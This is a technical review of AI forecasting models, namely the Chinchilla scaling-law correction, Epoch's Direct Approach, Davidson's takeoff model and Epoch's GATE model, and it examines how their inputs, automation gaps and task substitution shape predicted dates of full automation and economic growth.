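*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the DeepMind team's data points from a published chart and refitted the law. The new fit gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, against DeepMind's unrounded 0.339 and 0.285. One of the DeepMind team's lead authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used.

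With the new exponents, a tenfold change in either guess moves the unadjusted requirement by 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5, and the requirement itself falls from 10^35 to about 10^32.5. Convergence Analysis also applied the correction to Epoch's Python notebook, a separate version of the model with later dates. There, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. Correcting the curve-fitting mistake moved the forecast more than the narrower slowdown range of 5 to 100 did.

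*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms DeepMind's advice on how to split compute between parameters and data, but this only partly supports the forecast. The way the split changes with compute depends on the ratio of the two exponents, while the requirement depends on their size. If both were 10% smaller, the ratio would stay the same but the unadjusted requirement would rise by almost four orders of magnitude.

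The form of the scaling law is also uncertain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on such laws, found that choices of formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival. The two did about equally well when fitted to the full set of runs, but when they were fitted to a restricted set, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the rival's error on the farthest extrapolations.

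### The other inputs

Epoch AI gives two growth rates for spending on the largest training run. In the main text, it assumes 146% to 246% a year. In the appendix, it specifies a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points, which gives an 80% range of 34% to 91%. This distribution was the default before an update in October 2023.

The published output fits the main text better. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used the 34% to 91% range and got a median of 2036, while Epoch now reports 2029. The appendix also has an older range for algorithmic progress, so it seems to describe an earlier version of the model. Epoch made other changes in between, so only the released code can settle the question.

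The central values of the inputs give a similar result. They start from a $61 million run of about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 2023. Spending grows 196% a year until it reaches 0.14% of world output. Algorithms improve by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, up to a total of 5.2. Hardware improves by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, but the 0.10 that comes from specialized chips stops after a 250-fold gain. Developers then reach 10^32 operations after about 7.5 years, or 10.5 years with the appendix's spending growth.

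The next table shows the same calculation with one input changed at a time, at the median requirement and at the requirement for a K-performance ten times longer. These are rough calculations, not Epoch's results.

| Input | 80% range | Swing at 10^32 | Swing at 10^37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in image recognition | 0.24 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year | 4 years | 8 years |
| Multiplier from image recognition to transformative AI | 0.35 to 1.24 | 4 years | 10 years |
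| Limit on algorithmic progress | 2.2 to 12 orders of magnitude | none | 24 years |
| Share of world output | 0.0137% to 1.46% | 2 years | 5 years |
| Gains from specialized chips | 0.04 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year | 2 years | 7 years |
| Spending growth | 146% to 246% a year | 1 year | none |

At the median requirement, the same calculation gives a swing of 16 years for K-performance and 14 for the slowdown factor, so each guess matters more than any input in the table. The ranking of the other inputs depends on the requirement. If it is 10^32, developers meet it before algorithms reach their limit, and the speed of algorithmic progress matters most. If it is 10^37, the limit matters most, and the growth rate of spending has no effect because spending reaches its ceiling long before the milestone at every growth rate in the range.

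These calculations understate the delays. A tenfold longer K-performance adds about 10 years in these calculations, but it added 24 in the test by Convergence Analysis. The full model also samples cases with low limits and slow growth, and transformative AI did not arrive by 2100 in about a fifth of its default runs.

Hadshar found a different ranking after replacing some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from the tournament. Spending growth changed the output most, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the cost of the largest current run had little effect. The tournament's forecasts for spending growth were far below Epoch's range, so low that spending would stay under its ceiling for decades.

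Epoch's treatment of algorithms resembles Cotra's. Epoch started from the rate of progress in image recognition and used its poll to adjust that rate for transformative AI, with a median multiplier of 0.66. Epoch's later estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year would bring the date forward by about a year and a half at the median requirement.

### Does indistinguishable text show competence?

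Barnett defends the link between imitation and ability by arguing that any defect in a model's competence would show up in its output, where a judge could use it to identify the model. The argument is strong for an ideal judge, who has a slowdown factor of 1, but at that value the unadjusted median requirement is 10^46 operations. Epoch's 10^35 assumes a judge who is 53 times slower and so misses most of the evidence, possibly including the errors that separate a good paper from a merely plausible one. The slowdown therefore lowers the requirement but also weakens the claim that a model meeting it is competent. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge use tools and unlimited time, which would help, but a better-equipped judge would have a lower slowdown factor, which would raise the requirement.

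Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, thought it more likely that judges sometimes read evidence the wrong way than that they are simply slow, because judges who knew their slowdown factor could correct for it. Sempere also pointed out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake. The formula assumes that judges stop when they are only just sure enough, but one such mistake would make them much surer than that.

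The method treats E, the floor of the scaling law, as the true unpredictability of text, and the median requirement calls for a model whose loss is within 0.0044 of it. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E with a standard error of 0.03, and their value is 0.12 above DeepMind's. A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the lowest loss that one kind of model can reach on one kind of data. Barnett agreed that a real model would probably not reach the true floor, partly because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If a model's own floor is more than 0.0044 above the true one, no amount of compute will bring its loss close enough.

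Other readers questioned whether writing papers is a good stand-in for doing science. They objected that experiments require contact with the world, and that a new discovery is by definition unlike the papers in the training data. Barnett largely agreed with the first objection, and called the assumption that transformative AI would follow soon after high-quality reasoning "questionable". Barnett answered the second by saying that language models could already write original poems. If they hold, these objections would put transformative AI later than the model's date.

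There is also a strong reason to expect an earlier date, which is that a model may become competent long before it becomes indistinguishable from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu note that a Go program can play extremely well without playing like a person. Epoch's 5/7 adjustment is meant to allow for this, but Epoch chose the fraction by judgment. Without it, the median requirement goes back to 10^35 and the date calculated above moves about six years later, further than any input in the table moves it at the median requirement.

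## Davidson's takeoff model and the gap between partial and full automation

In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, AI does not speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute requirement and added a lower threshold, the effective compute at which AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The distance between the two thresholds is the automation gap.

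Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. About half of world output goes to labor, so AI that could take over 20% of the work would add roughly $10 trillion a year. A task counts as automatable only if organizations could profitably switch it to AI within a year and there is enough computation to replace everyone who does it.

The model's two main outputs are the date of full automation, when AI could take over all cognitive tasks, and the length of the takeoff, measured as the years between 20% and 100% automation. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, full automation arrives in 2044 after a five-year takeoff. Some inputs move the two outputs in opposite directions, so an early date doesn't imply a fast takeoff.

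### How automation feeds back into research

Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can enter their own values. The model's main defaults are below. Growth rates are continuous, so 100% a year means multiplying by 2.7 each year.

| Input | Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|
| Compute requirement, with 2020 algorithms | 10^36 operations |
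| Automation gap | 4 orders of magnitude (range 1 to 8) |
| Point at which investors "wake up" | AI can do 6% of tasks |
| Growth of inputs to hardware research | 4% a year before waking up, 17% after |
| Growth of inputs to software research | 20% before, 25% after |
| World spending on computation | 22% a year after waking up |
| Largest training run's share of that computation | grows 72% a year after waking up, until it reaches a cap |
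| Returns to research (r) | 1.25 for software, about 5 for hardware |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.5 |

The requirement is one order of magnitude above Cotra's median of 10^35, because full automation is harder than transformative AI. The software value of r assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. Davidson considered this conservative, since most measurements in particular domains give doubling times of one to two years. With the same growth in research, those doubling times would imply an r of about 1.6 to 3.1.

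The loop starts with investment. Once investors wake up, developers devote a fast-growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run. Davidson gives a continuous growth rate of 72% a year for this share, which is about a doubling, but also describes it as growing about threefold a year. The doubling fits better with the full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, in which total spending on the largest run initially grows by 97% a year.

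With human investment alone, growth in spending, hardware and software raises effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a larger share of the available chips.

Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can do. By default, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations and all of them at 10^36. The model's code derives the other thresholds from these two, which puts 5% at 10^30.6, 10% at 10^31.1 and 50% at 10^33.7.

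AI that can do research tasks adds to the research workforce. In a simplified version of the model, *Takeoff speeds report* gives the total research input as

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks AI has taken over. The growth rate of research input, I, is (1−f) times the growth rate of L plus f times that of C. If L grows by 25% a year and C by 100%, AI alone adds more than 25 percentage points to this rate once f passes a quarter. At f = 0.5, research input grows by 62.5% a year. With r = 1.25, software would eventually improve by 78% a year, compared with 31% from human effort alone.

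The full model is less generous, because the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x) as long as AI keeps pace on its own share. If AI's work on its share became unlimited, output would be multiplied by

1 / (1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. At ρ = −1 the exponent would be 2, and automating half the tasks could multiply output by at most 4.

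Physical equipment also limits the gains from AI labor. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labor with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise world output only about sixfold. The computation needed for experiments similarly limits software research.

More research input improves software and hardware, and a larger economy spends more on chips. All three changes raise effective compute, which lets developers train AI that can do more tasks and run more copies on the tasks it already does. Software improvements work immediately on every existing chip, while better chips have to be manufactured first.

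Davidson measured the effect of the feedback loop by removing AI automation from the model. Takeoff then lasts about 12 years instead of 5. AI automation also brings full automation forward by about six years, through both faster economic growth and faster research.

### What moves the date of full automation

In 10,000 simulations, Epoch and Davidson drew each parameter from between its conservative and aggressive values. They drew the compute requirement from Cotra's distribution, adjusted upward, and then repeated the simulations with a distribution whose median was 10^31.

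| Percentile | Date, median requirement about 10^36 | Date, median requirement about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or about two years per order of magnitude. The 80th percentile date comes forward by 26 years.

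Davidson's published ranking of inputs is for the takeoff only, but the report also gives the effect of several changes on the date.

| Change | Effect on the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Requirement of 10^39 instead of 10^33, with the gap widening from 3 to 6 | 2050 instead of 2038 |
| AI helps with research and production | about 6 years earlier |
| Longer thinking time replaces part of the training run | about 5 years earlier |
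| Faster algorithmic progress | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Faster growth in training spending than Cotra assumed | about 2 years earlier |

The compute requirement has the largest effect, as it did in Cotra's model, but the feedback reduces it. In Davidson's comparison, Cotra's method puts transformative AI in 2043 for the lowest requirement and 2062 for the highest, a difference of 19 years, which AI's help reduces to 12. When the requirement is high and the gap is wide, AI has longer to help before full automation, which makes up for some of the extra compute.

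The change in thinking time follows from how much computation would be available by then. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a math problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer with enough computation for a training run of 10^36 operations could also run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. A somewhat weaker AI given much more time to think might therefore achieve full automation with a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's report, rates this as a serious omission from the default settings, since developers would almost certainly trade a larger training run for more thinking time.

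The same reviewer objected to multiplying hardware by software, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Using a published comparison of two kinds of speech model, the reviewer calculated that one such advance would add a factor of about 150 between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations. At two years per order of magnitude, that would bring the date forward by about four years, nearly as much as AI's help does. The estimate rests on a single change of architecture, and nobody knows how many similar changes remain.

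### What moves the length of the takeoff

The same simulations give the years between 20% and 100% automation in the runs where full automation arrives before 2100.

| Percentile | Takeoff, median requirement about 10^36 | Takeoff, median requirement about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
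| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

For the parameter ranking, Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These had the most influence on the length of the takeoff, in order:

1. The compute requirement
2. The automation gap
3. How much research effort is wasted when more people work in parallel
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work
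6. How much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far longer thinking time can replace training

The requirement ranks ahead of the gap partly because it limits the gap, which is the distance the takeoff has to cover. If full automation required only three orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run, the gap could not be four orders of magnitude. A low requirement also means that the takeoff starts while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap by increasing that share. Davidson estimates that they could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude this way in two or three years, even without help from AI.

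The limit on the gap also helps explain why the median simulated takeoff is shorter than the five years of the best-guess run. The modelers rejected draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the takeoff to about four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens the takeoff further, to about three years.

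Epoch AI calls the parameter analysis "superficial". The analysis varies one input at a time, so it misses interactions between inputs. The reviewer asked Davidson to average each input's effect over the values of the others and to test pairs of inputs. The rejected draws show that interactions matter here, because many combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap are impossible.

Davidson's own probability distribution is wider than the simulated one. He gives a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years, but keeps the median at three years. He allows for a sudden jump in ability at the short end, and for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks at the long end.

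### Why a wider gap can bring full automation sooner

A wider gap lengthens the takeoff, but it brings full automation forward if the requirement for it stays the same. A simple calculation using two speeds from Davidson's best-guess run illustrates why, though this illustration is not a result from the model.

The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Full automation in 2044 after a five-year takeoff puts 20% automation, at 10^32, in 2039. Effective compute therefore grows by 7.5 orders of magnitude in 17 years, or 0.44 a year. During the takeoff it grows by four in five years, or 0.8 a year, mostly because AI is helping. The date of full automation is then

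2022 + (requirement − gap − 24.5) / 0.44 + gap / 0.8

with the requirement and gap both in orders of magnitude. The formula gives 2038 and 2049 for Davidson's scenarios with requirements of 10^33 and 10^39. The model's own dates were 2038 and 2050.

Now widen the gap from four to six and leave the requirement at 10^36. The threshold for 20% automation drops from 10^32 to 10^30.

| Automation gap | 20% automation | Full automation | Takeoff |
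|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2039 | 2044 | 5 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | mid-2034 | 2042 | 7.5 years |

Developers still have to reach 10^36, but they cover two more orders of magnitude with substantial help from AI. Each of those two takes 1.25 years instead of 2.3, so full automation comes about two years earlier. The effect in the full model is probably larger, because investors also start to increase spending faster at a lower threshold, 10^28 instead of about 10^30.7, and so do it sooner.

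The effect of a wider gap depends on which threshold moves. If full automation turns out to be harder, and its requirement rises to 10^39 while the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10^32, the gap becomes seven orders of magnitude. By the same calculation, full automation then arrives in about 2048, four years later than before. A modeler who learns that the gap is wider therefore needs to know whether the early tasks are easier or the last ones are harder.

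The model's code doesn't fully separate these two cases. It spaces the thresholds below 20% in proportion to the gap, so raising the requirement to 10^39 and the gap to seven orders of magnitude lowers the threshold for 5% automation from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. In the interactive version, this makes investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though the modeler meant only to make the hardest tasks harder.

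### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

Nobody has measured the automation gap. *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Gap suggested (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the compute requirement | sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Differences in difficulty between domains | about 5 | 4 |
| Obstacles to automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |
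| Limits of current AI | keep the 20% threshold above 10^27 | 3 |
| Progress within one domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Longer training horizons for harder tasks | more than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size in animals | about 3 | 2 |

The estimate for differences between domains comes mostly from Lukas Finnveden's projections of how GPT models' benchmark scores rise with training compute. In these projections, the first benchmark passes a score of 90% with four to five orders of magnitude less compute than the last. Davidson lowered this gap to three because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute, then added two because paid work is more varied than benchmarks. The addition is a guess equal to half the final estimate.

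The brain-size argument starts from studies suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 such steps, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If an AI model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude. Davidson recognized that this extrapolates a long way from the data and ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

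If fitting AI into part of a job takes a lot of reorganization, companies may not bother until AI can do nearly all of the job. Partial and full automation would then require similar abilities, which would be another reason to expect a small gap between them.

Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude between the training compute needed for partial and full automation, and would not have been surprised by one or eight. His estimate depends on the compute required for full automation, falling to two or three orders of magnitude if that requirement is 10^30 FLOP and rising to five or six if it is 10^38 or more. Gaps below about two seemed hard to reconcile with AI's uneven abilities, and gaps much above five seemed hard to reconcile with how quickly ability rises with brain size.

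The reviewer considered the gap probably the most important input to the model and rated the weakness of its evidence as a high-severity problem. The gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for AI. Progress within a single domain, such as Go, doesn't measure it, because AI can surpass the best people in one field while having made little progress in another. For the same reason, the comparisons with brains and IQ give at best a lower limit on the gap.

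The reviewer also objected to averaging these lower limits. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another that it is at least five, the gap is at least five. Davidson's estimate does look like an average, since the weighted mean of the five numerical suggestions in the table is 4.2. The criticism seems sound, and accepting it would raise the estimate to five or more. By the formula above, each added order of magnitude lengthens the takeoff by 1.25 years and brings full automation forward by about a year, if the requirement doesn't change.

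Widening the gap from one to eight moves full automation only from 2047 to 2040 in that calculation, but it lengthens the takeoff from just over a year to ten years. Thin evidence on the gap is therefore a bigger problem for forecasting the takeoff than for forecasting the date. The compute requirement affects the date more than the gap does, and Davidson took both the requirement and its uncertainty from Cotra.

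Current training runs offer a rough check on the lower threshold. After six years of algorithmic gains, a run the size of Grok 4's would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms if algorithms improved threefold a year, and about 2 × 10^31 if they improved sixfold. Under Davidson's default thresholds, the first figure falls below the point where automation begins. The second corresponds to automating about 13% of cognitive tasks, well past the point where investors start rapidly increasing their spending. Testing whether the default gap is right would require knowing both the rate of algorithmic progress and the share of work AI can readily take over.

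Davidson handles delays in adopting AI by counting only tasks that organizations could switch to AI within a year, which makes the gap smaller. The reviewer also doubted that a smaller gap can stand in for a delay. Ever-faster growth requires the time between an improvement and its use to shrink toward zero. If that time stays at several months, the takeoff follows a different path, however small the gap is.

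The reviewer also asked whether AI research would be automated early or late in the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Coding is easy to check automatically and AI companies have strong reasons to automate it, which suggests that research would be automated early, although it also takes deep understanding and creativity. In the simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research, compared with 2.9 years for the economy as a whole, because research automation often starts first. The more of this research developers have automated by the time AI can do 20% of all work, the faster they get from there to 100%.

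## Epoch's GATE model and the substitution between tasks

Davidson assumed a growth rate for AI spending. In GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary planner chooses the spending by weighing what AI would add to future output against what people give up today. GATE's final milestone, full automation, is also harder to reach than Davidson's because it requires AI to be able to do every economically useful task, including physical work.

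GATE produces both a path of economic growth and a date for full automation. Growth can surge years before full automation, so an input that changes one of these outputs may barely change the other.

### From investment to output

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips or pay for research, which makes either software or new chips more efficient. As in Davidson's model, only software gains improve the chips already in use. For both kinds of research,

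growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × spending^λ

θ is a constant that makes the formula match today's growth rate. λ measures how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. Their ratio, λ/φ, is the returns to research, r. The growth rate also shrinks toward zero as efficiency approaches a limit that the user sets.

Buying chips quickly is expensive, because factories and supply chains take years to expand. If the planner adds chips equal to s times the existing stock in one year, the average price per chip at the default settings is

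((1 + 2s)^4 − 1) / 8s

times the normal price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price per chip, and adding three times as many costs 100 times. About 30% of the chips wear out each year.

The automation module turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. The share stays at 10% until training runs reach a certain size, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. The planner divides compute between training and running copies of the AI, which the model counts as digital workers. One digital worker needs about 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest.

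The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers into a single quantity of labor, then calculates output as a constant × labor^0.65 × capital^0.35. The constant represents all non-AI technology, which the model holds fixed.

Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides the chips between training and running AI. It maximizes the total value of people's consumption over time, with future consumption discounted at 5% a year. By default the planner knows the whole future path of automation and can invest for it years in advance.

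### The inputs and their ranges

The table combines the defaults in Epoch AI's documentation with ranges from appendix D of *GATE*. For the returns to software research, it gives the spread of the estimates Epoch cites.

| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Automation gap, as a share of the distance from the largest run of early 2025 | 55% | 40% to 80% |
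| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| Limit on software gains | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 10^8-fold |
| Exponent of the cost of adding chips quickly | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Time needed to expand the chip stock cheaply | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

Epoch took the compute requirement from Cotra. Its default for ρ is roughly the midpoint between two estimates of substitution for the economy as a whole, neither of which measured substitution between tasks.

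Epoch's two documents give different returns to research. For software, the paper sets λ to 0.14 and φ to 0.32, a ratio of 0.44, while the ratio in the other document is 1.25. For hardware, the ratios are 1.8 and 5.2. The paper's ratios are lower because it multiplied λ by 0.35, to allow for the weak link between extra money and extra research labor, without adjusting φ to match. The difference matters most for software, where the two ratios fall on either side of one, the threshold for accelerating progress. Anyone comparing GATE runs needs to know which values each run used.

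### Where automation begins and ends

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations, 10.8 orders of magnitude below the default requirement. A gap of 55% of that distance is 5.9 orders of magnitude, so the share of tasks AI can do begins to rise that far below the requirement, at 10^30.6 operations.

Actual training runs can be smaller because, as in Davidson's model, letting an AI think longer can replace part of its training. By default, five orders of magnitude of extra running compute can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. The next table shows thresholds calculated from the paper's formula; Epoch did not publish them.

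| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed | Training run needed with maximum thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 10^29.4 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | 10^32.0 |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 |

The planner starts with the whole world's compute, 10^28 operations a year, and can put all of it into one training run. About 14 months of that compute is enough to reach the first threshold, even if the planner buys no chips. Real developers split the world's chips among competing companies and many other uses, so automation begins earlier in GATE than they could achieve it.

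Raising the requirement for full automation by one order of magnitude raises the 30% threshold by only 0.57 orders of magnitude, because the gap is a fixed share of the distance to the requirement and so widens as the requirement rises. Changing the gap alone moves the early thresholds but not the last one. The start of rapid growth therefore depends on both inputs, while the date of full automation depends mainly on the requirement and on how fast effective compute grows.

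### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

GATE uses the substitution parameter, ρ, to combine the labor on different tasks. Economists call tasks complements when ρ is below zero, and they use the term "Baumol effect" for the way the scarcest tasks slow growth.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks and supplies unlimited labor on them, while people stay in their old jobs. The total quantity of labor then rises by a factor of at most

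1 / (1 − x)^(1/|ρ|)

At the default ρ, the exponent is 1/0.65, or 1.54, so labor rises by a factor of at most 1.73 if x is 30%. At ρ = −5, the exponent is 0.2, and the same x raises labor by a factor of at most 1.07.

If the displaced people move to the remaining tasks, as they do by default in GATE, the exponent rises by one and the formula becomes the same as in Davidson's model.

| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.65, people stay | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −5, people stay | ρ = −5, people move |
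|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 6.4 | 21 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 35 | 350 | 1.6 | 16 |

These are multiples of the starting quantity of labor. How fast the economy grows also depends on how quickly AI gets from one row to the next. The next table shows annual output growth as AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, assuming unlimited AI labor on those tasks and no growth in capital.

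| ρ | People | Growth if this takes 2 years | Growth if this takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | move | 23% | 4.2% |
| −0.65 | stay | 13% | 2.5% |
| −5 | move | 10% | 2.0% |
| −5 | stay | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The speed of automation affects growth about as much as ρ does. Fast automation with strongly complementary tasks gives 10% growth as long as people can change jobs, while slow automation gives less than half that even at the default ρ. Growth nearly disappears only when tasks are strongly complementary and people can't change jobs, or when all three conditions are unfavorable.

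### What the simulations found

The newsletter article *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents Epoch's main results. With the model's default inputs, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, requires AI to be able to do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. These shares count the tasks AI can do, which may be more than it actually does.

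Potlogea and Ho thought the default results far too aggressive, so they tested three optional additions to the model that should slow growth:

- A research wedge makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when competitors share the benefits. They set it to 10.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Labor frictions keep everyone in their original job, even after AI takes it over.

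With all three switched on, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

In the default simulation, the planner invests 24% of world output in AI in the first year, or about $25 trillion. The research wedge alone barely changes this share, but adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15%, still around 80 times the $200 billion that GATE uses for actual spending on AI compute in 2024.

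Epoch has published less about the date of full automation. In its announcement of *GATE*, it reports that even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin gave some figures for particular inputs after trying the interactive version for Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

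| Inputs | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | surges in 2027 | about 2035 to 2040 |
| Gap of 40% instead of 55% | surges in 2028 | somewhat later |
| Requirement of 10^41 instead of 10^36.5 | reaches 10% a year in 2030 | second half of the century |

In the last row, raising the requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude delays full automation by decades, but growth still reaches more than three times its usual rate by 2030. By the formula above, the 30% threshold rises by only 2.6 orders of magnitude. The planner can cover the early orders of magnitude quickly by concentrating chips in one run and investing heavily, but the later ones take longer because software gains run out.

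The narrower gap delays both outputs. In Davidson's model, too, a narrower gap delays full automation.

These are single runs. Epoch has not published a systematic sensitivity study of GATE, nor has it published how many years each input adds to the date of full automation or how the inputs interact. The documentation lists the requirement, the gap and the returns to hardware and software research as the most important inputs "in our experience", and says Epoch plans to release a sensitivity analysis.

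A full sweep would also run into numerical problems. The program finds the planner's choices by improving on successive guesses, and *GATE* warns that extreme values of ρ or the gap can make the solution unstable. Some apparent effects at the edges of the ranges could therefore be numerical errors.

### Why the additions did less than expected

Potlogea and Ho expected Baumol effects to restrain growth more than they do in GATE. Their explanation is that developers can increase the supply of AI labor far faster than the human workforce grows, which has a large effect even when AI can do only a minority of tasks.

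The research wedge has little effect because GATE assumes that research spending has sharply diminishing returns. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.14, so a planner who counts only a tenth of the spending sees a growth rate just 28% lower. The wedge also applies only to research, so the incentive to buy chips remains.

Cutting investment has little effect because the first year's spending is so large that most of it goes to inflated prices. GATE's starting stock of chips performs 10^28 operations a year and would cost about $10 billion at normal prices. If the planner spent the whole AI budget on chips, $200 billion would add 1.3 times the existing stock, 15% of world output would add 4.9 times and 24% would add 5.5 times. So lowering investment from 24% to 15% of output reduces the first year's new chips by only 12%. The investment figure is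 therefore weak evidence about timelines, since a planner could spend far less and still get most of the chips.

In GATE, investor uncertainty disappears once AI can automate more than 30% of tasks, because the planner then knows that the pessimistic scenario was wrong. The model assumes that the scenario with the most automation is always the true one, so uncertainty can delay investment, but the pessimistic scenario can never turn out to be right.

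Even with a very low ρ, growth is explosive once AI can do every task, because no human tasks are left to hold back the rest. Lowering ρ only affects how much of the growth comes before that point. Displaced workers further reduce this effect by moving to the remaining tasks and adding to the supply of labor there.

Labor frictions probably caused most of the drop in growth in the combined test. In the rough calculation above, they cut growth from 23% to 13%, although *GATE* describes the effect of reallocation on growth as typically modest. The same calculation suggests that frictions and a low ρ would reduce growth much more together than either does alone. Potlogea and Ho don't list a lower ρ among the settings for their combined run, so their results don't show how much growth would remain if tasks were strongly complementary and people couldn't move between them.

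### The 23% forecast and its critics

With the default inputs, GATE forecasts 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely and recommend using the model for qualitative lessons. Their main lesson is that strong confidence in either direction is a mistake. They say they don't know why the model's planner invests so much more than real investors do.

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth as high as 23% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell reasoned that even if AI could immediately do all remote work, which is about a quarter of work, there would be no time to build the equipment needed to automate the rest. Growth that fast would require large average gains across the world, including among people who mine ore by hand.

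They also criticized the single value of ρ. GATE requires every pair of tasks to be equally substitutable, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as substitutable as washing someone's hair and cutting it. Benzell suggested choosing a very low ρ, since a few essential tasks can hold back the economy even if most tasks are easy to replace. This is a good reason to distrust a default based on an average, which doesn't show the few pairs that matter most. The value might also change over time. An AI that does a lawyer's routine work makes the lawyer more productive, but a better one might replace the lawyer.

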